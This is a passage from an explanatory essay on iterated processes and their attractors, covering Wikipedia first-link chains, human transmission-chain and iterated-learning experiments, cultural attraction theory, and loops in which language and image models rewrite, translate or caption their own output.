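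Popular articles also shorten paths, even when chains don't move towards broader subjects. In Gabella's data, the hubs that received the most first links included "United States", "Association football", "Moth" and "Village". None of the twenty biggest hubs was in the main cycle, which consisted of "Philosophy", "Education", "Learning", "Knowledge", "Fact" and "Verificationism". If only popularity mattered, most chains would close at one of these hubs, because a chain would be most likely to meet them twice. Hubs could therefore explain a good part of why paths are short, but not why they lead to abstract subjects.

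The random map may also overstate how easily a large basin forms. It allows a link to go anywhere, whereas real links usually go to related subjects, and such links can split a network into many small basins. *SHADE* (2024), a paper on labelling terms from the game Dungeons & Dragons with their broader classes, reports that only about 30 per cent of first-link chains on the Forgotten Realms wiki, a fan encyclopedia for one of the game's settings, lead to the same article or cycle. The paper suggests that first links there often go to an associated subject instead of a broader one. The two wikis differ in other ways, including size, but if the suggestion is right, the convention helps create Wikipedia's single large basin as well as its short paths.

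Word associations would be a purer case than Wikipedia links, because nothing in the task calls for a broader term. Psychologists give people a word and ask for the first other word that comes to mind. Someone who started at "salt" and always took the most common answer would probably go to "pepper" and then straight back. Many pairs like this would create many small basins. Someone who chose at random among all the recorded answers could leave such a pair, and would spend the most time at words that many other words bring to mind.

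### Following other links

Readers get trapped at the end of the chain because they follow only one link per article. Lamprecht and colleagues found that 94 per cent of English articles could all reach one another when every link was available. When readers could use only the links in the introduction, the largest group of mutually reachable articles fell to between 16 and 37 per cent, depending on the language. With only the first paragraph's links, it was 7 per cent in English, and with only the first link, it was four articles: "Philosophy", "Existence", "Ontology" and "Reality". Links nearer the top of an article are more likely to lead to a more general subject, and a reader who only moves to more general subjects can't get back.

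PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, ranks pages by the long-run share of time that a reader clicking links at random would spend on each. *The most influential philosophers in Wikipedia* (Rollin and Lages, 2025) applies it to nine language editions from May 2017. Its imaginary reader follows a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random article. The jumps keep the reader from getting stuck in a group of pages that link only to each other, and reduce the influence of the starting point to less than 1 per cent within 30 steps.

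In all nine editions, countries took the top places. Aristotle, the highest-ranked philosopher in the English edition, came 346th out of 5.4 million articles, and Plato came 686th. These ranks are for individual people, so we can't infer from them where "Philosophy" itself would rank. But this reader clearly ends up spending time in different places from one who follows first links, probably because articles on almost any subject mention a country somewhere, while the first link is usually part of a definition.

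### Other languages

Editors of other language editions also define a subject in the opening sentence, so their chains should be short and end somewhere abstract, though not necessarily at "Philosophy". This is roughly what happens. In February 2016, according to Lamprecht and colleagues, the main cycle included "Philosophy" in the English, German, French and Russian editions, "Psychology" in the Spanish and "Science" in the Italian. Dutch chains ended at "Knowledge" and "Know-how", and Japanese ones at "Person" and "Interpersonal relationship". The share of articles leading to the main cycle ranged from 67 per cent in Dutch to 97 per cent in English. In the seven languages that Gabella studied, the average path ranged from 12 to 24 steps.

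The Chinese edition fits less well. Gabella found three large basins there, containing 38, 27 and 22 per cent of the articles. One ended among "Matter", "Energy" and "Physics", another at "Solar system" and "Sun", and the last at "China" and "Chinese history", which are not among the most general subjects in an encyclopedia. A convention of defining things by their class evidently doesn't guarantee a single destination.

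Gabella attributes the differences to culture: Greek philosophy and science in Europe, and Confucian concern with human relationships in Japan. Lamprecht and colleagues suggest that the Japanese cycle comes from the language's elaborate system of honorifics. Both explanations came after the result, and it would be easy to think of more. Gabella also warns against reading much into which articles are in a cycle, and relies more on a steadier measure called betweenness. It counts how many of the shortest routes between pairs of articles go through a given article. "Science" has the highest betweenness in English, German and Italian, "Organism" in Chinese and "Japan" in Japanese. These differences may be partly cultural, but seven languages aren't many to test that on.

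### How an edit moves the destination

The warning about cycles is well founded. In July 2011, hisham.hm found that the chain went from "Philosophy" to "Reason" to "Rationality" and back to "Philosophy". In the data that Kelcey published a month later, "Reason" led to "Natural science" instead, and that one changed link lengthened the loop from three articles to 12.

Gabella followed the main cycle of the English edition for six months in 2017:

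| First of the month | Main cycle | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| March | Knowledge, Awareness, Quality (philosophy), Philosophy, Education, Learning | 96.1% |
| April | the same | 95.7% |
| May | Science, Knowledge, Awareness, Perception, Information, Question, Referring expression, Linguistics | 91.4% |
| June | Knowledge, Fact, Axiom, Premise, Logic, Argument, Philosophy, Education, Learning | 93.1% |
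| July | Knowledge, Fact, Experience | 92.1% |
| August | Knowledge, Fact, Verificationism, Philosophy, Education, Learning | 94.3% |

In every month, more than nine in ten articles led to the main cycle, but "Philosophy" was missing from it in May and July. "Knowledge" was the only article in all six versions of the cycle. The German edition changed even more. In February 2016, the cycle of "Philosophy", "World" and "Totality" had a basin of 95.8 per cent. Gabella found that the same three articles still formed a cycle in August 2017, but its basin had shrunk to 12.1 per cent, and most of the other articles led to a new cycle of 17 articles. The two studies extracted first links in slightly different ways, which could account for some of the change.

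Most edits have no such effect. More than 85 per cent of articles are not the first link in any other article, so changing the first link in one of them redirects only the chain that starts there. Changing the first link in "Modern philosophy" in 2011 would have redirected 3.4 million chains. As long as the links stay the same, a reader who leaves the cycle for a random article will almost certainly return to it, so the cycle is an attractor in the full sense. But an edit changes which article comes next, and this can remove the attractor overnight.

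Wikipedia's links came to lead to "Philosophy" without anyone planning it. Editors defined one subject at a time, following a guideline meant to help readers, and their combined definitions produced this result. Now that the effect is famous, some editors may be influencing it deliberately. In April 2024, someone edited the article "Awareness" so that "Psychology" came before "Philosophy". "Awareness" and "Psychology" then formed a loop, and according to Wikipedia's page on the effect, far fewer articles led to "Philosophy" afterwards.

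The page gives no new percentage. Open Culture's *Do All Roads Lead to Philosophy on Wikipedia?* (September 2024), a piece about a YouTube video, still put the figure at 97.3 per cent, but that count may be older than the edit. In one of its examples, the links from the article on the song "Plastic Love" lead to "Philosophy of language" but then loop through concepts, abstraction and logic.

Since the edit, people have repeatedly tried to switch the two links in "Awareness", and editors have argued about it on the article's discussion page. If some of them want the old destination back, the process is no longer entirely without a goal.

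## Chains of people passing on a message

In a transmission chain, one person sees or hears something and reproduces it, the next person works from that reproduction, and so on. Experimenters ask each person to be accurate, so every step has a goal, but nobody sets one for the whole chain.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the best-known early chains in 1932. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) describes two of them. In one, English speakers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale, and many of its supernatural details disappeared or turned into things familiar in England. In the other, people drew an Egyptian hieroglyph from memory, each working from the previous person's drawing. The hieroglyph looked like an owl at the start and like a cat ten drawings later.

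Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what they remember using what their culture leads them to expect, and that a chain exaggerates this. But he hadn't established beforehand what his participants expected, so the same explanation would have fitted if the owl had turned into a dog.

In 2007, psychologists in Louisiana ran chains on a task for which earlier research had shown what people expect. A student saw a blue bar, guessed how tall a red bar should be to go with it, and then saw the right height. After 50 rounds, the student made 50 more guesses without feedback. The next student was taught these guesses as the right heights. The students didn't know that their answers would train anyone else.

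The first student in each chain learned one of four rules for how the height of a red bar depended on the width of a blue bar: it rose as the width increased, fell, followed a U-shaped curve, or was random. Each rule started eight chains of nine students, for a total of 32 chains and 288 students. People usually expect the first rule, a rising straight line, and 28 of the chains ended on it. Three ended on a falling line, and one hadn't settled.

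Falling lines could last for a while. They appeared in 11 chains, seven of which had moved to the rising line by the end. The three that ended on a falling line might also have moved to the rising line with more students, so nine generations are too few to show whether the falling line is a second attractor or a metastable state.

### Why a chain forgets its first message

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved that chains of a certain kind of learner end up reflecting only the learners' expectations. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis about what the previous learner had in mind. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, multiplying each one by the chance that the hypothesis would have led to what the previous learner produced, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The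 updated probabilities are the posterior. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce something for the next learner.

Their main example has two languages, A and B, whose only word is "gavagai". Speakers say it when they see certain objects, and the two languages agree about half of all objects. A learner watches one speaker react to one object, and speakers make a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Every learner's prior gives A a 60 per cent chance. There are three things a learner can observe:

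- The languages agree about the object, so the learner finds out nothing and A stays at 60 per cent.
- They disagree and the reaction fits A. The chance of A rises to (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), or about 97 per cent.
- They disagree and the reaction fits B. The chance of A falls to (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4), or about 7 per cent.

If the first speaker uses A, the next five learners have a 76, 66, 63, 61 and 60 per cent chance of using it too. If the first speaker uses B, their chances of using A are 36, 50, 56, 58 and 59 per cent. Both sequences approach 60 per cent, which is the prior.

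To see why, imagine 1,000 of these chains at a moment when 600 speakers use A and 400 use B.

| What the learner observes | From speakers of A | From speakers of B | Learners who then pick A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 300 | 200 | 300 of 500 |
| A reaction that fits A | 285 | 10 | 285 of 295 |
| A reaction that fits B | 15 | 190 | 15 of 205 |

On average, 300 + 285 + 15 = 600 learners pick A, the same number as before. Among learners who make the same observation, the share who pick A equals the share whose speaker used A. Individual chains still switch between the languages, but on average as many switch to A as away from it.

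The general proof does the same thing in symbols. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, P(d|h) for the chance that someone with that hypothesis produces the data d, and P(d) for the overall chance of d when speakers' hypotheses follow the prior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior as P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d). If the current speakers follow the prior, the chance that the next learner picks h is the sum, over all possible data, of

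P(h|d) × P(d) = P(d|h) × P(h).

The probabilities P(d|h) add up to one over all d, because someone with hypothesis h must produce something. So the sum is P(h), and the next learners' hypotheses also follow the prior. This makes the prior the chain's stationary distribution.

The usual conditions for a Markov chain to converge from any start still apply. In the example, they fail only if the languages agree about nothing and speakers never make mistakes, because each language would then reproduce itself forever. Otherwise, giving learners more to observe slows the chain but doesn't change where it ends up. The first message is a single piece of evidence, but the prior affects every step.

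Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. This can depend on memory limits or on knowledge of other subjects, so a prior in this sense doesn't have to be innate, or even a belief.

### Giving people a prior

Xu and Griffiths tested the theorem by trying to give people a prior. Students at Berkeley played the role of new workers at a fish farm and learned to tell farm fish from ocean fish. The farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each student then completed 120 trials, seeing a fish for half a second in each and adjusting a second fish to match its width. The first student in each group saw the same evenly spread widths, and each later student saw the widths the previous student had set.

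The first students' answers averaged 4.22 and 4.21 cm. After 18 students, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The training had separated the averages in the right direction, but both ended well below the widths the groups had learned, and the gap between them was less than half the gap between those widths.

Xu and Griffiths suspected that the students already had ideas about how wide fish are. They ran further chains without the training and found a general bias that helped to explain the shortfall. Without a check like this, one could blame any failure of the theorem on an unmeasured prior.

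In their model, each answer is a compromise between the width the person has just seen and the width they expect, plus some random error. Without the error, the process is a contraction. If each person moves only a tenth of the way towards the expected width, a chain of 18 people covers 85 per cent of the distance. A bias too small to notice in one copy can therefore determine where the chain ends.

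The same thing can happen within one person. In another experiment, each student unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers, in three chains of 40 that started from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish. The researchers hid this by shuffling the chains together with 40 unrelated fish. The two groups' later answers averaged 3.32 and 4.01 cm, so the training had an effect here too. But the researchers excluded students whose three chains didn't meet, so we can't tell from this experiment how reliably one person's chains meet.

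### When learners pick the likeliest answer

The learners in the theorem choose hypotheses in proportion to how likely they think each one is. If they give A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance, they pick B 40 per cent of the time. People often choose this way too, as Griffiths and Kalish point out, but they would be right more often if they always picked the most likely hypothesis.

That small change has a large effect on the "gavagai" chain. Learners now pick A whenever the object doesn't help them distinguish the languages, because 60 per cent is more than 40. A speaker of B is therefore followed by a speaker of A 52.5 per cent of the time, 50 per cent because of uninformative objects and 2.5 per cent because of mistakes. A change from A to B requires a mistake about an object on which the languages differ, so it happens only 2.5 per cent of the time. In the long run, A's share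 is 52.5/(52.5 + 2.5), or about 95 per cent.

The strength of the preference hardly matters. Priors of 51 per cent and 94 per cent for A both lead to the same 95 per cent, because the result depends only on which language is more probable when there is no evidence.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found the same effect in a richer model. Their languages express four meanings, each with one of four types of form, which makes 256 possible languages. Only four of these are fully regular, with the same type used for all four meanings. The learners started with a weak preference for regularity, treating each fully regular language as only 1.7 times as likely as each fully irregular one.

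| | Combined share of the four fully regular languages |
|---|---|
| Prior | 2.3% |
| Long run, 10 examples per learner | 58% |
| Long run, 6 examples per learner | 70% |
| Long run, 3 examples per learner | 84% |

The fewer examples learners hear, the more often their preference determines what they learn. In *Simulating Language 8*, a lecture on this work, Kirby concludes that a feature found in every human language need not come from a strong innate constraint.

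The same caution applies to any iterated process that nearly always ends in the same place. Each step may have a strong bias towards that outcome, or a slight bias and a rule that always picks the likelier option. Repetition alone doesn't magnify a bias, since learners who choose in proportion to probability keep a 60 per cent preference at 60 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's explanation of Claude's bliss, that repetition magnifies a slight bias, is therefore incomplete without a further mechanism, such as that kind of rule or reinforcement within the conversation.

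Learners can also follow a rule in between. If they square the posterior probabilities and rescale them before choosing, A's long-run share is 68 per cent. Setting a language model's temperature to 0.5 does the same to its probabilities, but for one token at a time rather than a whole hypothesis.

It is hard to tell from a chain which rule people follow. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a made-up language from one another's output. In the first learner's language, speakers could say the same thing in different ways for no particular reason. This variation gradually disappeared, even though each learner showed only a weak bias against it. The chain may have exaggerated a weak bias, or the bias may have been strong but taken several generations to show. A learner who hears many examples will show little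 sign of even a strong prior, but a chain of such learners still ends at the prior.

### Stability without faithful copying

Bartlett's owl became a cat because people copied it badly. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that changes of this kind can also keep a culture stable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea, now called cultural attraction theory, to a book Sperber published in 1996. Even if people change a folk tale every time they tell it, the tale can stay much the same across a population if the changes tend towards one standard version. Points where the changes converge are called cultural attractors.

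Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes will usually correct the spelling automatically. If students only copied, the mistake would become the model for everyone who learned from their notes. Some things, such as the meaning of a word, can't be copied at all. A child can imitate the sound of "dog", but has to work out from a few examples that the word covers terriers and not cats.

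A state is an attractor only if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. Here the misspelling is the disturbance, and the student's correction is the return. In a chain of people, the next person sees only the latest version, so replacing that version halfway through is the same as starting a new chain. Testing for this return is therefore the same as testing different openings.

Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accept for the sake of argument that people reconstruct ideas and are strongly drawn to certain versions. They argue that it still matters whom people choose to learn from. In their model, beliefs about the Moon run from 0 (a conscious being) to 1 (a big rock). People can hold beliefs in between, such as that physics moves the Moon but its colour shows its mood, though these are hard to hold on to. Each learner takes a belief from someone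 else and shifts it halfway towards 0 or 1, depending on whether it is below or above 0.6. Learners also slightly prefer teachers whose beliefs are closer to 1, by 5 per cent at most.

In simulations with 200 people, the attractors soon drew the beliefs to the two extremes. The shifts then had no further effect, and the weak preference for certain teachers determined which extreme won. It moved the population towards 1, even though 60 per cent of the beliefs had started on the other side.

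Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, reply that this result depends on the model's deterministic attraction, in which a learner with a teacher at 1 always ends up at 1. If attraction is probabilistic, a few learners will end up at the other extreme, and both forces affect the outcome. A small calculation supports them. Suppose 1 in 100 learners with a teacher at 1 ends up at 0, and nobody moves the other way. The 5 per cent preference then keeps only 79 per cent of the population at 1. If 1 in 20 of these learners ends up at 0, the whole population eventually does too.

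People can apparently make such jumps often. In the bar-drawing task, seven of the 11 chains that produced a falling line had left it within nine students. The probabilistic version is therefore more realistic, at least for that task.

Scott-Phillips writes in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive* that both schools accept reconstruction but differ over how much it matters. Both also accept that a population can preserve an idea despite poor copying, for example if people learn from several others and average out the mistakes. Some critics object to how broadly the theory's supporters use the word "attraction". Claidière and colleagues count even selection, in which some versions spread better than others, as a special case of it. Under that definition, finding an attractor explains little until someone identifies what causes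 the attraction.

### When nobody forgets

The convergence theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way, and know how speakers produce what they say, including how often speakers make mistakes. It also assumes that each learner sees only the previous learner's output.

Real groups of people seldom share a prior. *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) studied chains of people with different expectations, and *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* summarizes the result as a win for the stronger biases, though in an indirect way. The "gavagai" chain, again with learners who choose in proportion to probability, shows how this can happen. Suppose a random half of the learners keep their 60 per cent prior for A, while the other half have a prior of 1 per cent. A's long-run share is then 24 per cent, below the two priors' average of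 30.5 per cent. The learners who are almost certain of B have more influence because evidence rarely changes their minds.

Self-talk meets this condition better than any group of people could, because both copies are the same model. The copies can still start with different information, as in the LessWrong set-up, where only one receives the seed prompt.

Self-talk clearly breaks the assumption that each step depends only on the one before it, because the chatbot receives the whole transcript every time. In the fish chains between people, by contrast, Xu and Griffiths confirmed that once they took the latest answer into account, the one before it had almost no bearing on the next.

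Suppose instead that every learner in the "gavagai" chain sees all the earlier reactions. The evidence now accumulates, and each chain eventually settles on one language for good. With the original 60 per cent prior, 60 per cent of chains settle on A and 40 per cent on B. The first reaction also has a permanent effect. If it fits B, only 7 per cent of chains ever settle on A, whereas in a chain without memory its effect would have mostly faded after five learners.

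Pólya's urn works in the same way. The chance that the next draw is red equals the probability that a Bayesian learner who started with no idea of the proportions would give to red after seeing every draw so far.

If the learners see everything and also pick the most likely language each time, 95 per cent of chains settle on A. So the similar endings that aryaj and colleagues found across seed prompts could come from a strong leaning or a weak one. The theorem can't explain them, because the copies can always see how their conversation began.

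The comparison is also limited because people in these experiments try to reproduce the message they received, while a chatbot talking to itself replies to each message and may well change the subject. The theorem applies more naturally to a model that repeatedly paraphrases a text, seeing only the latest version each time.

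## Language models rewriting and translating their own output

A program can run the same kind of chain for hundreds of rounds and, unlike a person, keeps no memory of earlier rounds. In the experiments below, a translation program or a language model applies one instruction, such as "paraphrase this", to a text and then to each result.

### Translating there and back

The website Translation Party translated a phrase from English to Japanese and back until it stopped changing. In *Translation with a Conscience*, Pasden (2009) entered "China and Japan will never get along", and the site ended on "China and Japan, please get along". The final phrase is a fixed point of the round trip. Language Log's *Cyclic linguistic attractors?* quotes a definition that calls this an equilibrium, where the sentence that comes back is identical to the one that went in.

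Suppose a program translates "I'm famished", "I'm starving" and "I'm very hungry" into the same French sentence, "J'ai très faim", and always translates that back as "I'm very hungry". After one round, all three English sentences have become "I'm very hungry", and further rounds change nothing. Translating back into English can also merge sentences. If "I'm really hungry" becomes "J'ai vraiment faim", and the program translates that as "I'm very hungry" too, a fourth sentence joins the basin of sentences that end up there.

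After one round of translation out of English and back, the only English sentences left are ones the program writes. After two, they are the ones it writes when translating its own output. The set of sentences can't grow, and it stops shrinking once no two of them produce the same translation. Each remaining sentence then either comes back unchanged or belongs to a cycle. Real translation merges many wordings. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) cites research showing that translation shifts text towards common forms and removes traces of the author's style.

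How well a sentence survives translation and back depends on the languages. *What Isn't Complexity?* (2015) reports that "To be or not to be that is the question" came back unchanged from both Spanish and Dutch. From Japanese it came back as "Because of a certain or because it is not, it is question?", and three more rounds each produced different nonsense. The paper calls this unstable, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the text would eventually settle. If a program always translates a sentence the same way, the loop must eventually repeat unless the text keeps growing, because there are only so many sentences of a given length. Such growth seems unusual. *An Empirical Accuracy Law for Sequential Machine Translation* (2020) found that texts shrank on average along chains of 284 translations through different languages. Still, according to Vice's *recursive good times with translation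 party*, a few phrases on Translation Party never settled.

A chatbot that samples its words may translate the same sentence differently each time, so it can leave a fixed point after reaching it. Geng and colleagues found much more variation in round trips by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, than in those by Google Translate, which nearly always gives the same output for the same input. In their 500-step runs, a new wording appeared about every two steps during the first 50, and every three to six steps after that. Only 5 to 11 per cent of runs had almost stopped producing new wordings by the last 50 steps.

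### Settling near the start, or far from it

Repeated translation can lose much of a text's original meaning. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used small open models to translate news articles, book summaries and film scripts into another language and back 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By round 10 of translation through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a rock. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion. By round 100, the compensation had gone to a small car.

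The researchers had another model estimate how many facts in each version agreed with the original. Translation using French, German or Dutch preserved the facts much better than translation using Thai or Chinese. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen less of some languages in training, though similarity to English could also explain much of the difference.

With French, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady when the temperature was just above zero, but it kept falling at temperature 1. The low-temperature loop therefore seems to settle almost at once, close to where it started. Each article seems to have its own stopping place, which very few other texts would lead to, so a loop can settle without bringing different starting points together.

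When each round of translation went through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.054 after 10 rounds and 0.04 after 100. Two simpler arrangements of languages and models also reached 0.04. By then almost none of the original facts were left, but this doesn't show that the articles converged, because they could all lose their facts and still end up as different stories.

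### Paraphrases that alternate

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of cycles. The researchers had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences, each 15 times in a row. The models saw only the latest version each time. For English, the researchers used eight models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, three of Qwen2.5, and Mistral 7B.

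One paragraph, written by a person, praised Australia for "an honest days pay for an honest days work" and its "spectacular landscapes". These are some of the phrases in later rounds:

| Round | Pay | Shops | Scenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | promoting fair compensation | lively shopping areas | stunning landscapes |
| 4 | advocating for fair pay | vibrant shopping districts | breathtaking landscapes |
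| 5 | promoting fair compensation | lively shopping areas | stunning landscapes |
| 6 | advocating for fair pay | vibrant shopping districts | breathtaking landscapes |
| 7 | promoting fair compensation | lively shopping areas | stunning landscapes |

Other parts of the paragraph were still changing. The original called Australia the best country in the world, but every version from round 4 onwards called it only one of the best.

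To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each version into the one from two rounds earlier, and scaled this number to a distance between 0 (identical) and 1. Their score is 1 minus the average distance, so exact repetition would score 1. The larger Llama 3 scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and the smallest Qwen2.5 0.86. These scores fall short of exact repetition, but versions two rounds apart were still unusually close, with average distances of 0.14 to 0.40, compared with a typical distance of 0.68 between a single paraphrase and its source.

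This score can't identify a cycle on its own, because a text that had stopped changing would also score a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared every version with every other. The odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones, as expected in a two-step cycle.

### Why a task that can be undone might produce cycles

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the previous round's text is always an acceptable answer, even though the model isn't given it. The instruction to paraphrase also makes the model less likely to return the text unchanged. If the model strongly tends towards a few wordings, and its most likely paraphrase of A is B, then its most likely paraphrase of B may well be A.

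A return from B to the earlier text isn't guaranteed, because the most likely paraphrase of B could be a third text. The researchers therefore measured how predictable each version was from the one after it. In the first rounds, the model would have been unlikely to get back to the earlier text, but soon it could predict the previous version about as well as the next one. The researchers say the reason for this still needs investigation. A two-step cycle is possible because the task can be undone, but that doesn't fully explain why the models settle into one so quickly.

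One variation supports this account. When the researchers showed the model both the current text and the one before it, and required the new text to differ from both, the loop repeated every three steps. The nearest acceptable text was now the one from three rounds earlier.

The other tasks are weaker evidence. Translating between English and Chinese scored 0.87, and switching between formal and informal style scored 0.65, but these loops alternate by design, since every second text is in Chinese or in the other style. In the translation loop, a high score means only that each round trip returned nearly the same English, which is an approximate fixed point rather than a discovered cycle. Polishing a text (0.86) and simplifying it (0.83) are hard to describe as tasks that can be undone, because simplifying a simple text again doesn't involve making it complicated. The experiments didn't include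 a task that clearly can't be undone, so there is no evidence that such a task would behave differently.

### Attempts to break the cycle

Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the versions differ more, but they still alternated, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. Choosing at random among four differently worded instructions had little effect. A longer instruction that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67.

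The cycle also persisted when four models from three companies took turns paraphrasing. With each round, the smaller Llama 3 became better at predicting the other models' paraphrases, so the models seem to largely share the same favoured wordings. Similar training text could explain this, although all four had also been through post-training.

The researchers also disturbed the loop by changing 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. Inserting or deleting words lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Some of this drop may come from the edits themselves, which count as differences between versions. Disturbing a settled loop once and then leaving it alone would test more clearly whether it returns to its earlier state.

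The method of choosing each paraphrase may have strengthened the cycle. By default, the model produced ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the most probable one. Among Bayesian learners, always picking the most probable option can turn a weak preference into near-certainty. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycle. Choosing the least probable one also weakened it, but changed the meaning more.

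### Looser tasks, weaker links to the start

A paraphrase has to keep the meaning of a text, which limits how much the text can change. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared paraphrasing with two less constrained tasks, continuing a text and writing a new one inspired by it. They started with 20 human-written texts, ran six models on each text five times for 50 steps, and scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

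They then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score. Suppose the line is final positivity = 0.4 + 0.2 × initial positivity. A text that starts at 1 will end at 0.6, and another 50 steps should bring it to 0.52. The values approach 0.5, the attractor's position, because the line is a contraction. The attractor's strength is 1 minus the slope, or 0.8 here.

Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero. Raising the temperature strengthened the attractors for the two more constrained tasks but not for continuing a text. This agrees with the translation results, where a low temperature kept the text close to the original.

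However, strength here measures only how little the starting score affects the final one. If the final scores were scattered at random, the slope would be zero and the attractor would have a perfect strength of 1. The attractor's position can also be misleading. With both Llama 3 models, the final positivity scores had two separate peaks, and a single average may fall between them, where there are few texts. Predictions from the first 10 steps did match the results after 50, and the toxicity scores themselves converged.

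They also compared two models before and after training to follow instructions. The training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty, but hardly changed those for toxicity and positivity. Post-training can therefore change where a loop settles, but a loop can also settle without it.

### Using a loop to read a model's expectations

If a model behaved like a Bayesian learner, repeating the right task would reveal its prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, GPT-4 predicted how long a man would live, given his current age. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. Each question was separate, so the model saw only the latest age. After 12 rounds in each of 100 chains, the researchers took the distribution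 of predictions as GPT-4's prior for lifespans.

GPT-4's most common values matched those from similar chains of people. The match was also close for film lengths and baking times. It was weaker for the reigns of pharaohs, which people overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately.

The method assumes that the model picks answers in proportion to the probability it assigns them. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) considers the possibility that a model answers deterministically instead, in which case the chain need not end at the prior.

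In the coin-flipping task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads, and a program used that estimate to generate the next ten. Most chains ended near 0 or 100 per cent. This could mean that GPT-4 expected coins to be heavily biased, but a model that simply repeated the share of heads it had just seen would produce the same pattern. Once all ten flips came up heads, it would estimate 100 per cent, and every later flip would also be heads. Starting from a fair coin, more than half of such chains would be stuck at 0 or 100 per cent within 12 rounds.

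Zhu and Griffiths made one independent check, using the priors they had recovered for cause and effect to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. For causes that produce an effect, the predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a prior that treated every possibility as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the figures were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior's errors were slightly larger on average. The iterated method is a reasonable way to find where GPT-4's answers settle, but it gives less certain evidence of the model's priors.

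### Pictures, captions and stormy lighthouses

Some loops lead from very different starting points to similar results. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator made a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the generator's next input. They chose 100 starting sentences to be as different as possible and ran each at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

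One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a crisis. The first picture looked like a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palaces. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

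They sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups that appeared at every temperature. The number of groups is weaker evidence than the similarity of the pictures, because the sorting method divides any collection into groups, and some of these are as broad as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds but didn't reach zero, so the loops kept moving within their motifs.

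Small changes between rounds don't prove that a loop has settled, because they can add up to a large change over many rounds. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive images in a similar loop were already very similar from the second round, and treated this as rapid convergence. In the lighthouse experiment, the stronger evidence of settling is that runs with unrelated starting points ended with the same kinds of picture.

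The 50-word limit probably contributes, because a caption that short leaves out most of a picture and the generator fills in the rest with whatever usually goes with those words. Similarly, the learners who heard only three examples of a language relied more on their expectations. The instruction to LLaVA also asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may favour storms and cathedrals over ordinary scenes. Running the loop with a plain instruction would help to separate the model's tendencies from the effect of the prompt.

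The researchers combined four image generators with four captioning models to see which half of the loop mattered more. The captioning model accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the description changed per round, and the generator for 0.2 per cent, so most of the variation had other causes. These figures cover only the size of each change and don't show which model determines where the description ends up. Hintze attributes the motifs mostly to the training images. Their common denominator "is what we take pictures of", he says in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model on different pictures.

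In a few runs of 1,000 rounds, a motif sometimes lasted for several hundred rounds before another suddenly replaced it. At least some motifs are therefore metastable, though they would look permanent in a run of 100 rounds.

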